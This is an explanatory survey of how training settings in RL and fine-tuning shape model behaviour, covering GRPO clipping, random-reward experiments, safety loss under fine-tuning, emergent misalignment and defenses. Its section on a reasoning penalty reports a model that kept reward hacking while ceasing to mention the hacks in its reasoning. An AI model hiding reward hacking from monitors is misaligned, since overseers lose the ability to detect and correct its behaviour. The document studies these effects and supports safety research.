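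With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to about 0.6 on one batch, and a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the largest increase is ε times the old probability, so likely tokens can gain more than unlikely ones. If the limit held exactly, a token would need at least 35 batches to reach 0.5 from 0.001, but only four from 0.25. In practice, one large step can overshoot the limit, because clipping only removes the gradient beyond it. The objective "maximize the average reward" includes no such limit, which in a run of fixed length favors solutions that the model already tends to write.

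Whether clipping does anything depends on the number of steps per batch. With one step, w is exactly 1 when the program computes the gradient, if the sampling and training software calculate the same probabilities.

Clipping can also limit the damage from bad rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic graders, describes experiments that flipped rewards at random and trained without clipping. The flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

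### Dividing by the spread and the length

GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards does more than change the relative strength of the KL penalty. It also changes the objective itself. With 0/1 rewards, a success rate p and large groups, the rescaled update is the gradient of

average over prompts of 2 × arcsin(√p)

and not of the average success rate p. Under the written objective, raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% is worth the same as raising another's from 50% to 51%. Under this one it is worth about four times as much, and so is a rise from 98% to 99%.

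*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of 16 responses. If only one is right, GRPO gives it a weight of 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer when half the group is right. The larger weight helps when the rare success came from good reasoning. But on a four-option question, pure guessing produces four right answers in 16 on average, and a lucky guess gets the same weight as a reasoned answer.

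Wang and colleagues replaced these weights with a constant for right answers and trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On four tests with a small set of possible answers, the average score rose from 38.5% with GRPO to 43.1%. On four tests with open answers, it barely changed. Two details make the result less convincing. On one of the tests, the gain from 6.0% to 10.8% amounts to four problems out of 83. Also, a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division and so gives the lone right answer about half as much weight, averaged 38.6% on the small-answer tests, almost the same as GRPO. If overweighted guesses were the main problem, Dr. GRPO should have scored higher than GRPO.

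Many versions of GRPO also divide each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong responses both have a written reward of zero and an advantage of −1, but one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000. Each token is weighted by −0.005 in the short response and −0.0005 in the long one, so the update discourages each token of the long response one tenth as strongly. Among correct responses, the division favors short ones. A model could therefore drift toward longer responses on problems it usually fails, although no term in the published reward depends on length.

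Liu and colleagues dropped both divisions when they introduced Dr. GRPO in 2025. Other papers are less explicit. Wang and colleagues include the division by length in the GRPO formula, while Chen and colleagues omit it. Shah and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives a token the same weight in a short response as in a long one. A reader who knows only that a model was trained with GRPO can't tell which version was used.

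### Training on random rewards

The clearest way to test what an update rule adds is to use a reward that carries no information. If a coin flip decides whether a response earns 1 or 0, every policy has an average reward of 0.5, so the objective is flat and its true gradient is zero. Single batches still change the weights, because some responses earn more than others by chance, but without clipping these changes should cancel out over time.

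In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion weights, on random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and on problems from a 2025 competition most of Qwen's gain disappeared. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

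Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the explanation. When a token has a probability of 0.9, clipping can block a decrease but not an increase, because the upper limit is above 1. Random updates then no longer cancel out, and the model's existing habits get stronger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, and in this account training made it do so more often. The explanation also fits the failure of other models, since strengthening a habit helps only if the habit is useful.

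Chen and colleagues dispute the size of this effect. They derive an upper bound on the correction that clipping makes to the objective and argue that it is too small to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more predictable, but they find that greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy.

The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero on a set of problems published after the model's release.

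Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. They also found that part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from formatting. Before this training, the model scored much lower when prompts used the official chat format, and much of the gain from training only brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format.

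This is strong evidence that MATH-500 exaggerates the gains for Qwen, but it explains less about the update itself. Memorized answers can raise the score only if something makes the model produce them more often, and a flat objective would not do that. Contamination and clipping could both contribute, if the model memorized solutions from contaminated data and clipping made it produce them more often. Long arithmetic is also a narrow test, because a change in reasoning style has little room to help.

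The third explanation is that a model strong enough in maths can benefit even from noisy updates. Wu and colleagues rejected this because a strong model should then have improved on the fresh arithmetic as well. Chen and colleagues support a version of it, reporting gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and conclude that contamination can't be the only explanation. But their experiments also rely mainly on MATH-500, so they don't rule out that the choice of test affected the results. They cite Oertell and colleagues, whose random-reward runs didn't improve reasoning consistently and sometimes damaged it.

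In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi considered the question still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They see agreement that test problems older than the model can make almost any reward look useful, and they recommend running a random-reward baseline alongside the real reward. Without that baseline, a developer who saw Qwen gain 29.1 points with true rewards would probably have credited the whole gain to the reward.

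### A penalty that reached the wrong text

In the KL and GRPO examples, the code measures the right quantity but changes how it affects the weights. A program can also measure the wrong quantity and follow its gradient correctly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes such a case at Google, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

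*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, but words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

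A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a shortcut raises the reward by 0.7 and the intended penalty is 1, so that a shortcut always costs the model 0.3. If the penalty applies only when the reasoning mentions the shortcut, its average size depends on how often that happens. At the starting rate of 88.8%, a shortcut still costs 0.19 on balance, and training discourages it. But training also discourages the mention. Once the rate has fallen to 63.6%, a shortcut gains 0.06 on balance, and the same penalty no longer prevents it. (The 0.7 and the 1 are invented, and the two rates are Google's.)

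The comparison run supports this explanation, because the use of words associated with hacking stayed roughly constant when Google hid the reasoning in an otherwise similar run. This evidence is from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Dragan and Popa cite this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

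## Same fine-tuning loss, different safety behaviour

Google's misplaced penalty was an accident, but ordinary settings can also change how safely a model behaves. Much of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Many developers fine-tune a model that already refuses harmful requests on their own data. Earlier studies found that this weakens the refusals even when the new data are harmless.

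### Harmless data and gentler settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested how much of this damage comes from the training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with responses, and minimized ordinary cross-entropy in every run. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation combines gradients from several batches before each step, so it acts like a larger batch. Slower-learning runs got more epochs to catch up.

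The team then gave the models 520 harmful requests. After training with the settings of an earlier study, the model gave a harmful response to 15.96% of them, or 83 requests. With the best settings the rate was 4.62%, or 24 requests. The better settings did not make the model less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following marked from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. (The paper also gives a score of 3.88 for the first run, but the tuned model beats either figure.)

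Large steps caused most of the harm. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the harmful-response rate stayed high however many epochs the model trained for. At lower learning rates, it could fall to about half while the model stayed as useful. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the original model's weights. As they increased the noise, the model stopped refusing harmful requests well before it lost much of its usefulness. The model therefore seems to keep refusing only while its weights stay fairly close to the original ones, and a run with large steps can move them too far while still learning the new task well.

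A third version kept a running average of the weights during training and lowered the rate further, to 2.7%. The table shows the three versions for Llama and two smaller models, all fine-tuned on Dolly. The last column shows how often the models properly answered a separate set of harmless but complicated prompts.

| Model | Harmful responses: standard / tuned / averaged | Harmless prompts answered: standard / tuned / averaged |
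|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion weights | 16% / 5% / 3% | 80% / 75% / 80% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 63% / 13% / 3% | 89% / 80% / 88% |
| Phi, 3 billion | 49% / 18% / 2% | 83% / 78% / 79% |

The tuned models answered 5 to 9 points fewer of the harmless prompts, so part of their improvement probably comes from refusing more in general. Weight averaging mostly avoided this cost, but the published formula does not explain why it worked so well:

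new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × current weights

The best result used m = 0.25. At that value, the original model's share of the average falls to about a millionth within ten steps, so the formula should give nearly the same weights as ordinary training. The code may do something that isn't in the formula.

The measure of harm is also crude. It counted a response as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry", "illegal" and even "Hello!", so a model that called a request illegal and then carried it out would have passed. Kim and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). Llama's average fell from 1.59 with the standard settings to 1.34 with the tuned ones and 1.02 with weight averaging. Measured from the minimum score of 1, tuning the settings reduced harm by 43%, compared with 71% by the keyword count. Tuning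 also did little against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The tuned Llama model still gave harmful responses to 49% of them, compared with 57.5% with the standard settings.

The data mattered at least as much as the settings. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, produced no harmful responses by the keyword count. Fine-tuning on ten examples designed to make the model absolutely obedient raised the rate of harmful responses to 46%, though the best settings brought it back to zero.

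### Learning the same task with less damage

Developers could avoid most damage by choosing a tiny learning rate, but the model might then not learn the task. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, looked for a schedule that avoids this trade-off and leaves the loss as it is. Their starting point is a bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks. The length of the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the current loss, so a step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by at most a constant times η × √loss. To keep that product steady, they set

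η = base rate / √(recent average loss)

up to a maximum of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A loss of 4 gives half the learning rate of a loss of 1. The rate therefore rises as the model learns, while the usual schedule lowers it.

One task was to teach models invented facts about 200 fictional authors. The table compares the new schedule with a conventional one on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and HaluEval tests whether it can identify an invented answer.

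| | Conventional schedule | Loss-adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new facts | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Change on four general benchmarks, average | −9.6 points | +0.1 points |
| Change on TruthfulQA | −13.9 points | −2.6 points |
| Change on HaluEval | −9.8 points | +3.3 points |

A low learning rate with a conventional schedule also limited the drop on the general benchmarks to 1.5 points, but the model reached only 65.8% on the new facts. So the timing of the large steps mattered as well as their size.

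This is close to a direct test of the argument, because the loss and the data are the same and the two models learned the new facts equally well. It is less clear that the bound explains the result, because the proof covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling cancels much of the effect of the gradient's length. Prashant and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights and measured truthfulness and general ability, not refusals.

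### Differences from the seed alone

Any comparison of settings also has to allow for chance differences. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Dolly and on Alpaca, a similar dataset. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They repeated every run with five seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe instructions each model carried out.

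In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly carried out 73% of the instructions with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap comes from random sampling when the models generated their responses. But every fine-tuned model was substantially less safe than the one it started from, so chance affected only the size of the damage. The drop from 83 harmful responses to 24 that Kim and colleagues found is too large to dismiss as sampling luck, but smaller differences between single runs should carry little weight.

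The two teams also disagree about the effect of training for more epochs. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level, while Kim and colleagues found that it could fall at a low learning rate. The two studies used different models, trained different weights and ran different tests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and with the program that judges the responses.

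In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage. Most of the damage therefore came from how far the human answers differed from the model's own, rather than from fine-tuning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same for forgetting in general.

### Emergent misalignment

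A model trained on harmful data can learn much more than the examples contain. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this result.

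Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, as it was trained to do, and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

They then tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice and was otherwise normal. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned. When they diluted it enough to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. What did work was an extra term in the loss:

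loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + coefficient × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

With this term, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the team removed the term and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again.

The KL term changes the loss, so the difference between 40% and 0% does not show that the same complete loss can produce different behavior.

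The team's comparison of the two solutions on the medical data alone is more informative. The broad solution had the lower training loss. It also needed a smaller change to the weights, and random noise in the trained weights damaged it less. Optimizers are often biased toward small changes and robust solutions, so these two properties may have contributed to the result. But even without those biases, the lower loss would have favored the broad solution.

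One possible reason that misbehaving everywhere helps a model imitate bad medical advice is that a narrow model has to recognize when the bad advice is wanted, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes occasional failures. Suppose the broad model always gives the target token, which here is the harmful one, a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. A narrow model might give it 0.62 in 98% of cases but only 0.01 in the 2% where it fails to switch to bad advice. Its loss would be higher, at 0.56, even though it predicts slightly better in most cases. One weakness of this hypothesis is that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and a narrow model could avoid most failures by giving bad advice whenever it was unsure.

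The return to broad misalignment is some evidence against the importance of the starting point, because training on the medical data alone led to the same kind of behavior whether it started from the original model or the narrow one. In the two-weight example, by contrast, the two starting points led to permanently different answers.

The same team also obtained narrow models without the KL term, by training for many epochs on very few examples. About four examples were enough for the smallest LoRA adapter, and 15 to 25 for a larger one. The loss formula was the same, but the models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

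The size of the KL coefficient also mattered. With a small coefficient, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the broad behavior, but it was suppressed below the level the test could detect.

Although the broad solution changed the weights less, it changed the model's behavior more. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large, even on medical questions. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to keep the KL divergence small, but a preference for small weight changes would have favored the broad solution here.

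### Schedules that made no clear difference

If training settings affect which solution a model reaches, some way of training on harmful data might teach the model the task equally well but leave it better aligned elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it partway through, or moved it up and down in cycles of different shapes. They also varied how long the rate took to rise at the start.

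They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in alignment score. On the 24 questions that earlier studies had used, the gap reached 17 points out of 100. It shrank steadily as they added questions, and with 200 or more it was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Since this is the largest gap among many pairs, noise alone could account for much of it.

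The training loss itself was a better predictor of alignment. Runs with lower loss on the financial advice were usually less aligned. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, so loss accounted for about 71% of the variation between runs. On 200 ordinary user questions, the correlation was 0.51, and loss accounted for about 26%.

This is evidence against a strong version of the thesis, in which the schedule could determine whether a model is harmless or harmful at the same loss. It fits what Soligo and colleagues found, since many different schedules should lead to a solution with a lower loss. The settings still matter, because the learning rate and the stopping point affect how low a loss the run reaches. The search covered only one model, one dataset and LoRA training, and it varied only the schedule. Zhang and colleagues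 note that their runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment.

The results probably differ from those on harmless data because the datasets train different behaviour. Nothing in Dolly rewards a model for obeying harmful requests, so the drop in refusals is a side effect, and gentler training can avoid much of it. Training on risky financial advice pushes the model toward harm directly, so a model that learns the advice better has moved further toward harm, whichever training schedule it followed.

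Small features of the data can be mistaken for lasting effects of the order of training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. As few as 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and the second round of bad advice then had little effect, as though the model had become immune. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

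### Defenses during training and what they cost

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models cannot choose their data, but it controls the training program. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defenses that such a company could build in. They wanted a defense to prevent broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning what the customer's data teach, even when that is narrowly harmful. They tested these methods:

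- A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to the original model's.
- LDIFS, a similar penalty, applies to the model's internal activations instead.
- Persona steering adds a direction associated with "evil" behavior to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The training data then have less reason to push the weights that way.
- Inoculation prompting does something similar in words. During training, the model's instructions tell it that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
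- Interleaving mixes in ordinary helpful examples, here 5% extra. In the improved version, the team chose examples that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, and left out refusals.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, averaged over four harmful datasets on code, law, medicine and security. Each result comes from a single run. "Incoherent" answers are those the judge model rated as making little sense.

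| Defense | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
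| Interleaving, chosen examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Only the KL penalty and LDIFS add a term to the loss. Persona steering changes the model's activations during training, and inoculation prompting changes the training prompts, but both leave the cross-entropy formula unchanged.

Each defense that worked had a drawback. The KL penalty and persona steering both prevented much of the narrow learning. The KL penalty also kept the model from learning a harmless task, an invented arithmetic in which, for example, a plus sign means multiplication. On the three versions with changed symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached at most 1%. But the penalty helped slightly on questions in Faroese, a language that the original model could barely handle. It therefore seems to block tasks that contradict what the model already does more than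 tasks that are merely new.

Persona steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on school maths from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, the model ended at 66%, and with the strength used in the table, it fell to 38%. Inoculation prompting and interleaving did not slow the model's learning.

Kaczér and colleagues recommend interleaving with chosen examples, which requires 5% more training data and one round of scoring to select the examples. The same 5% was less effective on a model with 32 billion weights. After training on bad medical advice, 7.9% of that model's general answers were still misaligned, down from 35.4%. Reducing this to 0.4% took 50% more training data.

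For the KL penalty, the result depended heavily on the coefficient. These are the figures for the 7-billion-weight model after training on bad medical advice:

| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers, general questions | Bad advice, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

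At 0.01 the penalty hardly protects the model, and at 1.0 the model learns almost nothing from the data.

Soligo and colleagues trained a model that often gave bad medical advice but no misaligned answers on other subjects. No coefficient in this table produces that result. The two teams used different models and data, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the results probably differ because of where each team measured the divergence. Kaczér and colleagues measured it on the medical examples themselves, so the penalty opposed the change that training on those examples produced. Soligo and colleagues measured it on other subjects, where they wanted the model to stay the same. That requires examples from those subjects, and a company would have to guess in advance where a customer's data might do harm.

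## Which settings change the result and which only change the cost

In the tests of defenses against emergent misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice much less often with a larger KL coefficient than with a smaller one. Longer training would probably not have closed that gap, because the coefficient changes the optimum. Other settings mostly affect how quickly a run reaches it.

A setting changes the result if runs with different values of it reach models that behave differently, however long they train. Otherwise, it changes only how much compute training takes. In the two-weight example, doubling the learning rate changes only the compute, since gradient descent still ends at the same point, in about half as many steps. Moving the starting point changes the result, because the two runs end at different points no matter how many steps they take.

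Whether two models behave alike depends on what you measure. A setting could leave maths accuracy unchanged but affect how often a model refuses harmful requests. A setting that changes only the cost of training can also matter a lot in practice, because most runs stop early.

### What a fair test needs

Most comparisons of settings use the loss, but equal loss is weak evidence of equal behavior. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modified AdamW so that a copy of the model takes one small step on each of several batches in turn, and AdamW then uses the copy's total movement as the gradient. This adds a pull toward weights at which the batches' gradients agree, although the stated loss has no term for it. In models with 3 billion weights, validation loss was 1.606 with ordinary AdamW and 1.602 with the modified version, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was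 44% with ordinary AdamW and 59% with the modified version.

That 15-point gap is unusually large. At 1 billion weights, the losses were identical and the GSM8K scores were 18% and 20%. The larger modified model did slightly worse on one set of hard science questions. But a developer who saw only the two losses would have had no reason to suspect a 15-point difference.

A fair test has to measure behavior outside the training task and tune each alternative separately. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, took a widely copied AdamW recipe for a model with 100 million weights and changed only its learning rate, which made training up to twice as fast. Many new optimizers had claimed a twofold speedup over baselines like that one. Using the same settings for every optimizer would not make the comparison fair, because the best weight decay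 was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

The runs also need equal compute and should be compared at the end of the planned run. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so a comparison at an intermediate checkpoint may rank them incorrectly. Finally, the test needs several seeds to distinguish a small effect from chance.

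### ScaleRL: the ceiling and the speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on separating the two kinds of effect in reinforcement learning. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems with checkable answers and no KL penalty. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, and they fitted this curve to the results:

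R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B describes how steeply the curve rises. A setting that changes only how much compute the run needs affects B or C_mid, while one that changes the result affects A. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences in A of up to 0.02 as noise.

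| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch size 768, about 14,000 tokens per response) | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| About 32,000 tokens per response | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, same batch size | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer responses both slowed training but raised the ceiling on the pass rate. If the standard and large-batch runs both start at a pass rate of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the standard run leads by 0.60 to 0.53 at 16,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run overtakes it only at about 38,000. A team with only 16,000 GPU-hours would have been right to pick the standard recipe, despite its lower ceiling.

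Khatri and colleagues also varied the algorithm. When they had the final layer of a GRPO-like baseline calculate token probabilities in 32-bit precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. At lower precision, the machines that write responses and the machines that update the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio that clipping depends on. Replacing the clipped loss with CISPO, which limits how much weight a token gets but never removes its gradient, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. With the clipped loss, raising the upper clipping limit raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it.

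Performance was about the same whether the advantages were scaled by the spread within each prompt's group, by the spread across the batch, or not at all. This choice does change how much each prompt counts, as the arcsine formula for GRPO shows, but an average pass rate wouldn't reveal which problems had improved.

The team then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time every ceiling stayed within the margin of error. Going back to the clipped loss reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77 and otherwise made no clear difference. So the choice of loss, which had changed the result in the weaker recipe, changed only the compute needed in the stronger one. Precision behaved similarly at 8 billion weights, although the larger Scout model still did better with the 32-bit calculation. Whether a setting changes the result or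 only the compute needed therefore depends on the recipe.

The paper contradicts itself about the method of passing new weights to the machines that write responses. It reports in the main text that the method mainly affects efficiency, but claims in an appendix that the method shifts the ceiling.

The ceilings are also extrapolations. A power law fitted to the first half of the team's longest run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, while the curve above predicted 0.645, close to where the run leveled off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears far beyond the budget of most runs, and that extrapolation is highly reliable up to about twice the compute in maths but less so for coding and planning. Most developers never reach the ceiling, so the speed of a recipe helps determine which model they release.

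The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. This matters particularly for batch size because small-batch runs stopped improving on other benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

### Optimizers, batches and schedules in pre-training

Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They defined speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs. The best optimizers reached a speedup of 1.4 on the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon's lower loss did not improve its average score on ten benchmarks, which was 66.98% compared with 67.15% for AdamW. By these measures, the choice of optimizer slightly changes the number of tokens needed but not the result.

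Even the ranking of optimizers depends on other settings. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimizers at each batch size and trained every model on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP, which like Muon and Shampoo works on whole weight matrices, was best for batches of up to a million tokens. At two million it came third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. With 1.7 billion tokens, the largest batches allow only about 800 steps and the smallest about 13,000. The results show which optimizer reaches the lowest loss on a fixed number of tokens, but not that the models would still differ after much longer training.

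*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) suggests a reason tuning narrows the differences between optimizers. In a simplified model, the best learning rate depended on the optimizer. When each of the seven optimizers used its best rate, the part of the loss that shrinks with more data was inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data, so eight times as much data halved it.

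Changing the learning-rate schedule can save more compute than changing the optimizer. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compared lowering the rate to a tenth of its peak, the common practice, with lowering it linearly to zero, and tuned the peak for each. A model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per weight when the rate fell to zero than after 200 when it fell to a tenth, using 60% less compute.

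If pre-training is the last stage, that seems to lower the cost without changing the result. But if the model will be fine-tuned, the schedule with the lowest pre-training loss may not give the best assistant. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that models do better after fine-tuning if pre-training never lowers the learning rate, and it criticizes earlier schedule studies for evaluating only the stage they tuned.

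The published learning rate may not be the quantity that matters. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports nearly identical loss curves for runs with rising, falling and wavelike learning rates when the size of the weights was adjusted to compensate.

### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

Searching for the best learning rate at full size would be very expensive, so developers tune it on a small model and transfer it. A common method is maximal update parameterization (μP), which rescales the starting weights and the learning rates so that training stays stable as a network gets wider. For the learning rate, the rule is

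rate for the large model = tuned rate × (width of the small model / width of the large model)

A learning rate of 0.016 tuned at a width of 256 becomes 0.001 at a width of 4,096, so two papers could report rates that differ by a factor of 16 for equivalent settings.

The rule covers width, but the best learning rate also depends on the amount of data and the batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best rate changed much less with either of these when the schedule lowered the rate to zero, and they warn that earlier tests of transfer may have mixed up the two effects. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula for each sensitive setting as a function of model size and data. For AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best from a full search.

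Transfer thus works well for saving compute, but the tests measure only whether the large model reaches a low loss. A learning rate that is good for the loss may not be the best one for anything else.

### Two algorithms with the same reward and divergence

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a stricter comparison measures how much reward each algorithm earns at each distance from the reference model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares two algorithms this way. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older method, from which GRPO takes its clipping. The new method, KLQ, learns to predict the penalized reward that will follow each token, and computes the policy from these predictions using the exact solution of the penalized objective.

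The researchers used KLQ and PPO to train models with a billion weights to summarize Reddit posts and to reply in conversations, using a range of KL coefficients. The two algorithms produced much the same curve of reward against KL divergence, and the differences looked mostly like noise. This is plausible because they also proved that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO.

Yet GPT-4o mini, as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every coefficient on both tasks. The test used only 32 prompts per task, each judged in both orders, and few repeated runs, so the preference could be due to chance. If the preference is real, the choice of algorithm changed something about the responses that neither the reward nor the divergence measured.

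### The case that most details wash out

The strongest evidence that tuning removes most differences comes from pre-training. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted the loss of over 6,000 checkpoints on general text against their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Checkpoints trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, and changing the learning rate, schedule, weight decay or model size only moved them along it. Llama and Mamba, two very different network designs, had average benchmark losses of 4.78 and 4.75 after training on the same collection of web text. Switching Mamba to pages chosen for their educational value lowered its loss to 3.88.

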